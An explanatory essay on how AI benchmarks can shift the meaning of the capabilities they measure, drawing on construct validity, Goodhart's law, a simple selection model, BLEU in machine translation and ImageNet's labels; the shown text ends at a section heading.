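# How AI benchmarks come to redefine the capabilities they measure

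## What it means for a measure to redefine a capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MNIST, one of the best known, is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A program names the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent, and researchers regard the problem as solved. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice of benchmarking to the late 1980s. By then DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded many projects that made grand promises about translation and vision, and it had trouble telling whether anyone had made progress. It settled on narrow problems, shared data and scoring on examples that the systems had not been trained on. Benchmarks began as an aid to funding decisions and are now the main way the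 field decides which ideas to keep.

Nobody wants a digit reader for the sake of MNIST. Behind a benchmark there is usually an ability that people care about, such as translating well or writing software that works, and the score stands in for it. Scores and abilities can come apart, and most criticism of benchmarks is about how they do. A less familiar change can happen as well. After years in which a benchmark settles which systems survive, people may come to understand the ability itself as whatever the benchmark scores. The word stays and its meaning moves. The name for this here is redefinition, or drift of a capability concept. (Machine-learning engineers use "concept drift" for something else, a change in data over time.)

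### A reading test

Suppose a primary school wants its pupils to read well, meaning that a child can follow an unfamiliar story and then tell somebody what happened and why. That ability is the *target property*. Checking it properly takes a teacher half an hour per child, so the school uses a quicker test. Each child reads a set page aloud for one minute, and the teacher counts the words read correctly. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The page, the time limit and the counting rule together make a benchmark.

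Reading speed is a reasonable proxy for reading ability. A child who stumbles over every third word tends to lose track of the story, and in the first year the fast readers are mostly the children whom teachers would have named as good readers anyway.

The school also has to choose how to teach. One method drills children in reading fast, and another has them discuss stories with each other. The effects of drilling show up in the word count within weeks, while those of discussion show up mainly in conversations that nobody scores. Drilling has more *benchmark legibility*, meaning that an existing benchmark can readily score its effects. Definitions also differ in legibility. "Reads 120 words a minute" is a highly legible definition of a good reader, while "understands what she reads" is much less legible but closer to what the teachers wanted.

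### Construct validity

Whether the word count is a fair measure of reading is a question of *construct validity*. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets it out at length. "Construct" is the measurement theorist's name for a target property. The paper defines it as an attribute that a tester assumes people have and show in their test performance, such as cheerfulness or latent hostility. Construct validation is necessary when the tester has no criterion that is "entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured".

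Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. Someone who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also consider that it might measure academic ambition instead, so the tester looks at what else the scores correlate with. In the example, they correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with how badly the student thinks under painful electric shocks (0.55). They have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. None of these observations defines anxiety, but together they support interpreting the score as anxiety rather than ambition. Construct validity is the degree of that support.

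Cronbach and Meehl distinguished an attribute from any one way of measuring it. They point out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept "time since the last feeding" as its meaning, because that measure leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, would allow that definition. At the school, the corresponding evidence would be an *external criterion*, which is evidence about reading from outside the one-minute test. For example, a teacher could ask a sample of children to retell a story and check whether those who read fast on the test do it better.

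Researchers have applied these ideas to AI. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The researchers reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots, and found that 53.4 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity.

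How much evidence a benchmark needs depends on what people want to conclude from it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is decent evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but far weaker evidence that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning, because that conclusion goes much further beyond what was measured. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general structure as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, justify an inference I. Without further assumptions in A, a score supports conclusions only about performance on more data of the same kind, and even those require test data that are independent of the models and numerous enough.

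At the school, A in this formula includes the empirical assumption that children who read faster aloud understand more, which could turn out to be false. If "reading well" comes to mean reading fast aloud, the assumption becomes true by definition, and nobody has a reason to check it any more. Schlangen's *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) helps explain the danger. It argues that a language task gets its value from its connection to some capability of language users, and that naming that capability takes terms from a theory of language. A field without such terms can identify the capability only by pointing to the task.

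### Goodhart's law

The usual warning about proxies comes from monetary economics. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years it had broken down. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the worst breakdown almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

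Goodhart turned this into what he calls "a jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The better-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it helps to tell students apart.

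Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds, each with a different mechanism.

- *Regressional.* Any imperfect proxy contains some error, so whoever picks the highest scorers is picking partly for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
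- *Extremal.* Selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, and the link between recorded wind and storm damage then changes.
- *Causal.* Somebody intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link. In a hypothetical case from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both long and good; select for length, and the answers get longer without getting better.
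- *Adversarial.* Other people, with goals of their own, act on the measure. The standard story, possibly a legend, has British authorities in India paying for dead cobras and residents breeding cobras to collect the money.

The four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe often occur together. In all four, the goal is a fixed function of the state of the world, and its relation to the metric breaks down. Strathern's statement that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target also assumes a separate goal, since people can only judge the measure to be bad if they still have their own idea of what it should measure. A measure redefines a capability when people lose that separate idea too.

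### Inflation, selection and redefinition

People who complain about "teaching to the test" may mean any of three things that can go wrong at the school.

Suppose the children practise the set page at home. Their scores rise from 90 words a minute to 120, but they read a new page at the same speed as before. This is *score inflation*, where the score rises without a matching rise in the target property. Everybody still means the same thing by reading. In AI, the most commonly suspected cause is *contamination*, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a formal treatment of how benchmarks lose value, groups contamination with leaks and deliberate optimisation as sources of systematic bias, a predictable gap between score and quality. Testing the children on a new page reveals the inflation, and testing a model on new questions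 often does too.

Now suppose nobody practises the page. The school compares its two teaching methods honestly, finds that the drill produces higher counts, and drops the other one. Ten years later its pupils read quickly but follow stories rather badly. Every score was an accurate count of words, but the school used those scores to choose a method that didn't teach comprehension. This is *selection of candidates that lack the target property*, and testing the pupils on a fresh page would not reveal it, because they really can read any page fast. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls the underlying weakness "proxy substitution". A system that succeeds by exploiting statistical regularities in the proxy task is indistinguishable, on that benchmark, from one that has the intended ability. If the shortcut also needs fewer resources or scores a point higher, developers will tend to choose it.

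Measures are more likely to redefine capabilities in AI than in schools. An intelligence test gives standard tasks to people who already function outside the test. Schlangen observed in 2020 that language benchmarks were used to train systems as well as test them, so a system might have no competence outside the task. General-purpose models have since become less dependent on training for a particular benchmark, though developers still use benchmark scores to choose among designs.

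*Redefinition* is a change in what a group, such as a school's staff or a research field, counts as having an ability. Teachers might at first say that a boy reads fast but doesn't take much in. Some years later, they write "strong reader" on the report of a boy who reads the same way, and mean it. Redefinition differs from surrogation, which is business researchers' term for an individual's habit of treating a measure as the thing measured, because it changes how the whole group uses the word. It can happen without score inflation. Scores could stay flat for twenty years while "good reader" came to mean a pupil who scores well.

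### Telling whether a word has changed

The working test for redefinition is whether an earlier description of the capability, with a known date, would classify today's systems differently from present usage. Neither a rise in scores nor a complaint that a benchmark is bad can settle whether redefinition has happened.

At the school, someone would look for a description of good reading from before the one-minute test took over. Suppose a handbook from that time describes a good reader as a child who can retell a new story in her own words. The fast boy fails by that description but passes on the current report card. Both verdicts concern the same boy on the same day, so they can't differ because his reading improved. If the staff had still called him fast but shallow, the two verdicts would agree, and the test would not have redefined good reading, however misleading his score.

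The test has limits. The old statement may be one person's opinion, or too vague to classify anything. If it describes only the task and not the ability, it will trivially agree with the benchmark. Many benchmarks also lack an agreed definition to go back to. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles and found that 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested. *The Evaluation Trap* recommends fixing the definition of a capability before evaluating it. That would improve benchmarks and leave a dated record against which to check later usage.

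### What selection does to the winner

A small model shows how much ability a field can lose through selection alone, and why the loss is hard to see afterwards. Give every candidate system a true ability T and a benchmark-specific gain G, meaning whatever lifts or lowers its score without affecting the ability. Its score is

S = T + G.

Suppose T and G are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0, and with standard deviations 1 and σ respectively. A hundred candidates take the benchmark, and the one with the highest score wins.

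The variance of S is 1 + σ², because the variances of independent quantities add. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 2.51, so the expected top score is 2.51 × √(1 + σ²). To get from the score back to ability, note that T and S are jointly normal, which makes the best estimate of T a straight line through zero with slope Cov(T, S)/Var(S). The covariance of T with S is just the variance of T, which is 1. Hence

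E[T | S] = S / (1 + σ²).

Because the scores alone determine the winner, this also holds for the winner, whose expected ability is the expected top score divided by 1 + σ².

| Standard deviation of G | Expected top score | Winner's expected true ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

With no benchmark-specific gain, the winner is the most able of the hundred candidates. When gain varies as much as ability does, half of the winning score is gain. When σ is 2, the highest winning score in the table belongs to the weakest winner, whose ability about 13 per cent of all candidates would exceed. Selecting by score is still better than picking a candidate at random, which would give an expected ability of 0.

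El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model in general form. Across all candidates, the correlation between ability and score is 1/√(1 + σ²), or 0.71 when σ is 1. Among the top 1 per cent of scorers it falls to about 0.30, so the order at the top of a ranking is a much weaker guide to ability than the ranking as a whole. Only 16.0 per cent of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

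This case is mild because it assumes a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, under this assumption, the correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero very slowly, and stricter selection never makes the winner worse. If the gains instead have a heavy tail, with a few candidates gaining enormously, and that tail is thicker than the tail of ability, the correlation at the top can turn negative, and stricter selection then does harm. Contamination could plausibly produce such a tail if a handful of models have seen most of the answers and the rest have seen none.

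If a field's researchers get better at finding gains specific to the benchmark, the field moves from the second row of the table to the third. Top scores rise from 3.55 to 5.61, while the winner's expected ability falls from 1.77 to 1.12. Anyone who keeps S and T separate can describe the problem as scores rising while ability falls.

Suppose, however, that people have come to use "ability" to mean the score, S. The winner's ability is then 5.61, the best ever, and the gap between score and ability is S − S, which is zero whatever the data. What used to be error now counts as skill. The systems and their consequences for users haven't changed, but "scores rose and ability fell" is now a contradiction. A parent at the school who notices that her fast-reading son cannot follow a letter can still complain, but she may well be told that his reading is excellent and his trouble is with comprehension.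 Comprehension is what the reading score was meant to measure, but it is now treated as a separate, optional skill.

To recover the gap, someone has to bring back the earlier meaning of the word and show that it differs from the present one. That takes answers to four questions about any benchmark under suspicion:

1. What was the target at the start? The best source is a dated statement by people who wanted the ability, from before the benchmark became the standard.
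2. What did the measure select? This covers the systems and designs that won, and also those that lost or that nobody pursued because the benchmark could not readily score them.
3. What does the word cover now? Papers, product announcements and ordinary professional usage all count, and they may disagree.
4. How strong is the evidence of a change? Rising scores are no evidence at all. An old definition and a current one that give opposite verdicts on the same named system are strong evidence, more so if both come from the same research community and neither was one person's eccentric view.

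## Machine translation and the BLEU score

Machine translation has unusually good records for answering these four questions, because people kept rating translations by hand throughout the years when researchers ranked systems by an automatic score. The target property is also well documented. In annual evaluations that NIST, the US standards agency, ran as part of a DARPA programme, judges scored every translated sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and again for adequacy. Fluency ranged from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English". Adequacy was how much of the meaning of a human translation the machine's version also expressed, from none to all. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reprints the scales as they stood in 2005.

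Ratings like these are slow and expensive to collect, and a developer who changes a program several times a day cannot wait for them. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published an automatic substitute for human judges called BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy".

### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. For each n from one to four, it calculates the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the machine's translation that also occur in a reference. This share is the precision, pₙ.

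Two corrections stop cheap tricks. The first is clipping: an n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, an output consisting of the word "the" nine times has a single-word precision of 2/9 and not 9/9. The second is a brevity penalty, BP, for outputs that reach high precision by leaving most of the sentence out. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

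BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Suppose the reference is "the minister refused to answer questions about the budget", and four systems produce the following.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused the minister to answer questions about the budget | 9/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.68 |
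| the minister agreed to answer questions about the budget | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| the minister would not take questions about the budget | 6/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.35 |
| questions about the budget | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The third output is the only good translation, but it scores about half as high as the first, which is barely English, and the second, which means the opposite of the original. It scores low because the human translator happened to choose other words. A second reference containing "would not take questions" would recover most of the lost score, and Papineni's group designed BLEU to use several references. But *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) points out that researchers had used only one in recent years.

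Researchers generally compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than a single sentence, so that many accidents in individual sentences average out, and they usually multiply the result by 100. Averaging does not fix BLEU's weakness on word order. Cutting a translation wherever two neighbouring words form a pair found in no reference, then rearranging the pieces, never lowers the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated that a translation of 18 words and punctuation marks with ten matching pairs has (18 − 10)! = 40,320 such orderings. The number was above 10⁷³ for some sentences from one of the best systems of 2005, but it shrinks as translations get closer to the reference.

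### Which systems did well on BLEU

The leading research systems of that time were statistical and phrase-based. They learned from existing translations how people usually render short runs of words, and built their output from these pieces. This suited BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. Developers strengthened the fit by tuning the systems' internal settings for the highest BLEU on a sample of text. Rule-based systems worked instead from dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote. Their wording could be correct and still differ from a particular human translator's.

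Callison-Burch and colleagues tested whether this mattered. They compared Systran, a commercial rule-based system, with two phrase-based statistical systems that they trained on French and English proceedings of the European Parliament. One was trained on the full collection of 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on a sixty-fourth of it, an amount chosen to put its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and adequacy. By their ratings, BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. The test favoured the statistical systems in one respect, since they had learnt parliamentary phrasing from the same source as the references, but most benchmark comparisons also used training and test text of the same kind.

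A second example in the same paper needs more care because it involves a system that was not fully automatic. In NIST's 2005 Arabic evaluation, the entry that human judges placed first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries in the comparison were all phrase-based. BLEU accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in adequacy ratings among those six (R² = 0.87), but 14 per cent when the human-aided entry was included. BLEU worked well for comparing systems of the same kind, but much less well for comparing systems of different kinds.

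Mathur and colleagues report that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of translation between English and German at WMT, the field's annual competition, was low for most of the years from 2006 to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems were taking part and getting low scores. By 2016 few teams still entered such systems, and BLEU's record may have improved partly because the systems it scored too low had mostly disappeared. The field may still have been right to drop them, since by 2016 human judges also rated most of the remaining rule-based entries below the statistical ones. But a high correlation in later years is weak evidence of how BLEU would have scored a design that nobody was entering any more.

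Researchers used BLEU to select ideas as well as whole systems. Some groups had tried adding grammatical structure to statistical translation, or a component to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word, and had seen no gain in BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested re-evaluating that work with human judges.

It is harder to say whether BLEU delayed neural translation, in which a single network reads the source sentence and writes the translation word by word. Researchers had tried small versions by 1997, but the approach overtook phrase-based systems only in the mid-2010s. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count this delay among the costs of benchmark-driven selection, while granting that benchmarks eventually confirmed the neural approach. Their case would be strong if an early neural system, like Systran, had been rated well by people but scored badly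 on BLEU. Their argument rests on dates instead, and a simpler explanation for the dates is that computers and text collections were too small. Once neural systems were good, the benchmarks did not hold them back. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) credits neural systems with overcoming many weaknesses of phrase-based translation, and according to Mathur and colleagues, most automatic metrics correlate highly with human ratings of neural systems.

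### What counted as an improvement

By the 2010s, researchers who wrote that a method improved translation nearly always meant that it raised BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers that compared translation systems at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these papers, 98.8 per cent reported BLEU scores, and 74.3 per cent reported BLEU with no other metric or human evaluation of quality. For 2019 and 2020, the share relying on BLEU alone was 82.1 per cent.

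Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, with evidence that they agreed better with human judges. Of these, 89 per cent never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences other than the papers that introduced them. Marie and colleagues suspect that authors wanted numbers they could compare with earlier work, and that they had a sense of how much improvement a BLEU point represented. Reviewers also enforced the use of BLEU. In a public collection of reviews from 2017, one reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a paper with "only METEOR results and no BLEU". METEOR is a rival metric that gives credit for synonyms.

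Researchers' sense of what a BLEU point was worth was mostly mistaken. Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese-to-English output from WMT 2020 and replaced a single sentence with one word repeated 10,000 times, and the score for the whole test set fell from 25.5 to 18.7. Splitting the unaltered output and its references into words by another common method raised the score from 25.5 to 27.8. Yet nearly 40 per cent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from other papers. In the same WMT 2020 contest, NiuTrans's system led Tohoku's by 1.1 BLEU points, which most papers would have presented as a clear advance, but the human judges put Tohoku's first.

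Mathur and colleagues compared differences in BLEU score with human ratings for all 1,362 pairs of systems that competed in the same language pair at WMT 2019. Most published papers report gains of one or two BLEU points. When the difference was that size, human raters saw a real improvement about half the time. Even when it was three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality.

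They also explained why BLEU had looked better than this. Researchers usually judge a metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings across all the systems in a contest. One or two terrible systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, because any metric will give them low scores. For English to German, BLEU's correlation across 22 systems was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 without the two outliers. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation directly with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

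Under the earlier model of selection, the correlation should be weaker among top scorers, and the organisers of WMT 2019 had reported such a drop. But Mathur and colleagues found that correlations were unstable in any small group of similar systems, good or bad, and thought there was too little data to show that metrics fail specifically among the best systems.

BLEU also spread to other tasks. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) found that it was used for summarising and question answering as well as translation, and that in 80.2 per cent of cases it was the only metric used.

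### The human parity claim

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The team had used BLEU to guide the system's development, but the claim did not depend on it. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) called comparison with reference translations nearly useless for output this good, because a perfect translation may look nothing like the reference. The team used human raters instead and defined parity in two ways. Under the intuitive definition, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent to a human's. To make this testable, the team assumed that people can measure quality by scoring individual sentences. Under the resulting statistical definition, a machine reaches parity if its scores on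 a test set do not differ significantly from those of human translations.

Bilingual crowd workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately an English translation conveyed a Chinese sentence. The best system averaged 69.0 and a commissioned human translation 68.5, a statistical tie. WMT's own human reference translation averaged 62.1. The study was careful by the standards of the time. The team repeated the ratings on several subsets of the text, dropped raters who failed to notice deliberately spoiled translations, and released the data.

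Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, re-evaluated the same machine output and human translation with a different method. They hired professional translators to choose the better of two versions. When the translators judged single sentences alongside the Chinese source, they preferred the machine 49.5 per cent of the time and the human 41.4 per cent, with the rest ties. The difference was not significant, so the Microsoft result held for single sentences. When the translators compared whole articles, the machine's share fell to 37.0 per cent and the human's rose to 52.0 per cent, which was a significant difference. Other raters, who judged only the quality of the English, preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole articles.

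In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translated each sentence separately and called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Raters who saw only single sentences could not have noticed this inconsistency, because each name is tolerable on its own.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, found further weaknesses. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The results also depended on who did the rating. Two professional translators rated the human translations clearly higher than the machine's, while three language-technology researchers, all native speakers of Chinese, showed no significant preference and agreed with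 each other less. This is a problem for defining parity as the absence of a statistically detectable difference, because careless raters make a difference harder to detect.

The dispute over parity nearly met the working test for redefinition. Parity had two meanings, which led to opposite conclusions about the same system translating the same material. If the sentence-level meaning had become standard, a machine that gives one app three names in six sentences would have counted as equal to a professional translator. That meaning did not become standard, and the reply appeared within five months. The organisers of WMT 2018, whose own raters had scored an English-to-Czech system above the human reference, warned against reading that result as parity. Companies were less cautious. The translation firm SDL said that year that it had "cracked" Russian to English, a statement that *Attaining the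 Unattainable?* lists among the hyperbolic claims of large developers.

### From BLEU to learned metrics

WMT could correct the field because it had always used human judges. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reported both BLEU scores and manual ratings of fluency and adequacy for that year's contest among 14 teams. From 2008, the organisers ran a separate contest for metrics, scoring each by how well it agreed with human judgments.

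*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) has a subtitle beginning "Stop Using BLEU". For three language pairs, professional translators and trained raters marked every error they found, with the surrounding text in view. A minor error usually counted for 1 penalty point, a major one for 5, and a sentence too garbled to analyse for 25. BLEU ranked last of the 13 metrics that use a reference translation in how well its scores matched these human ratings.

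The metrics at the top of the table were neural networks. Developers make a learned metric such as COMET or BLEURT by training a language model on past human ratings to predict how raters would score a new translation. It can recognise that "would not take questions" means much the same as "refused to answer questions". In a comparison of 564 pairs of systems, the best learned metric, MetricX XXL, agreed for 86.2 per cent of the pairs with human raters, most of them professionals, about which system was better, compared with 70.7 per cent for BLEU.

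A different set of human ratings reversed the order of the two metrics. For translation into English, WMT had used crowd workers who saw a reference translation and could not read the source. BLEU agreed with their judgements 65.3 per cent of the time, and MetricX XXL 62.0 per cent. Freitag and colleagues concluded that these workers had an incentive to compare the surface of the two texts quickly without understanding them. This is roughly the comparison BLEU makes by counting. Human ratings are therefore an external check on a metric only if the raters judge the translation itself rather than its resemblance to a reference.

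Learned metrics are better proxies, and developers soon began to optimise for them. The usual method is re-ranking, in which a system generates many candidate translations of a sentence and uses a metric to select one. In one version, minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system selects the candidate most similar to all the others, as measured by the metric. In the terms of the earlier model, the system selects the highest S among hundreds of candidates for every sentence, so any gain specific to the metric accumulates in the output.

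In a small experiment of this kind at the 2022 contest, the organisers drew 256 candidate translations per sentence from one modest system and used BLEU, COMET and BLEURT separately to choose among them. Choosing by COMET yields high COMET scores almost by construction, so error counts are a more useful comparison. For English to German, the translations chosen using BLEU averaged 0.96 error points, compared with 1.08 for COMET and 1.11 for BLEURT. For English to Russian, the averages were 1.85 for BLEU and 2.10 for COMET. For Chinese to English, the order was reversed, with 3.00 for BLEU, 2.87 for COMET and 2.51 for BLEURT. The differences are modest and cover only three language pairs, but the metric that agreed best with people when comparing finished systems did not reliably select better translations.

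In 2025 the WMT organisers published an early ranking by automatic metrics, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), so that teams could write up their entries. They warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their output, and said that the official ranking, based on human evaluation, would replace it.

General-purpose language models have taken over much of the field, and WMT's annual reports have been somewhat sceptical of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites the reports for 2023 to 2025. The 2023 report is titled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", the 2024 report says that machine translation "is not solved yet", and the 2025 report calls for an end to "easy test sets". The 2026 report, which *Pearmut* (2026) lists as forthcoming, is about human evaluation "at scale".

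*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* also gives metrics a more modest role. In prediction-powered estimation, a metric scores every translation, people rate a sample, and the differences between the two sets of scores on that sample are used to correct the metric's average. A metric's value then depends on how much human work it saves. Papineni's group wanted something similar in 2002, but this method checks the metric against human ratings every time it is used.

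### Whether the meaning changed

For about a decade, researchers used BLEU to decide which methods to publish as improvements. A student who learnt the field from the papers of 2019 could easily have concluded that a better translation is one with a higher BLEU score.

The evidence that the concept itself changed is much weaker. The closest example is WMT 2020, where the usual reading of BLEU scores and the human ranking gave opposite results for two named systems. But researchers treated such conflicts as errors in BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a higher score did not guarantee a better translation, and Mathur and colleagues said much the same in 2020. Readers may have ignored the advice in 2006, but both statements made sense to them, and neither would have if "better" had come to mean "higher BLEU". The question Microsoft asked its raters in 2018, how accurately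 a text conveys the meaning of the source, is also very nearly the adequacy question of 2005.

The unit of translation did narrow. People who order a translation want an article or a contract, but for years the field's raters judged single sentences in random order. BLEU was not the main cause, because NIST's judges were already marking sentence by sentence in 2005. Judging this way was cheaper, and the systems also translated one sentence at a time. Human evaluation therefore had the same limits as the systems it was supposed to check, and few researchers minded until those systems were good enough to tie with people on single sentences.

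## Object recognition and ImageNet

Translation researchers could check BLEU against human judgments every year, but ImageNet, the best-known contest in computer vision, scored entries against a fixed answer key. For most of a decade, researchers designed systems to match that key. If competing on a benchmark reliably ruins it as a measure, the effect should be visible in ImageNet. Several teams have looked for it, and the results of two of the most careful studies largely supported the benchmark.

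ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges English words from general to specific. The ImageNet benchmark is a smaller set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, taken from an annual contest that began in 2010. A system made five guesses about each test image and was marked correct if any of them matched the image's single label. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 16.4 in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and to 3.57 in 2015, when ResNet won, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained person gets about 5 per cent wrong, so people sometimes called ResNet's performance "super-human". The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, but the images stayed in use. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, is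 still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

### One label per image

Early researchers had a much broader goal. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". By the 2000s the field had settled on narrower tasks, though some were less narrow than ImageNet's. The older PASCAL contest had only 20 classes but let an image belong to several of them, so a photograph of a woman on a horse counted as both "person" and "horse".

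ImageNet gave each photograph one label, and the label came from a search query. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, describe the procedure. The creators searched the web for a class such as "whippet" and showed the results to paid online workers, who ticked every image that contained a whippet. The instructions told them to ignore anything else in the picture. The workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were, which is a handicap when the set includes 24 breeds of terrier. (The contest's organisers had added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder.)

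Tsipras and colleagues had new workers identify all the objects in 10,000 ImageNet images. More than a fifth contained objects from at least two classes. In nearly a third of those, most workers picked a main object other than the labelled one. For example, some photographs labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet, mainly show a military uniform. Networks still gave the official label for such images far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. They had probably learned that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform".

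Allowing five guesses was meant to account for this ambiguity, but it is a crude solution. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

Some of the progress on ImageNet may have come from models learning the quirks of its labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the 50,000 images that researchers use as a test set, allowing several per image, and rescored about 19 published models. Each point gained on the old labels was associated with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

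They also compared the models with an imaginary oracle that knows every correct label for an image and picks one at random. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle would match the official label only about 30 per cent of the time. Two of the leading networks matched the official label 71.1 per cent of the time. A system can beat the oracle only by predicting which of several correct labels is the official one. In the earlier model of selection, that skill is part of G, the benchmark-specific gain.

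Tsipras and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet scores also gave answers that people were more likely to accept, including when those answers differed from ImageNet's labels, so the progress involved more than fitting the labels.

ImageNet's labels contain more errors than researchers thought in 2012. Volkov and colleagues spent far longer on the same 50,000 images, using trained annotators who revised the class definitions as they worked. They judged about 12 per cent of the labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

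### A second test set from the same recipe

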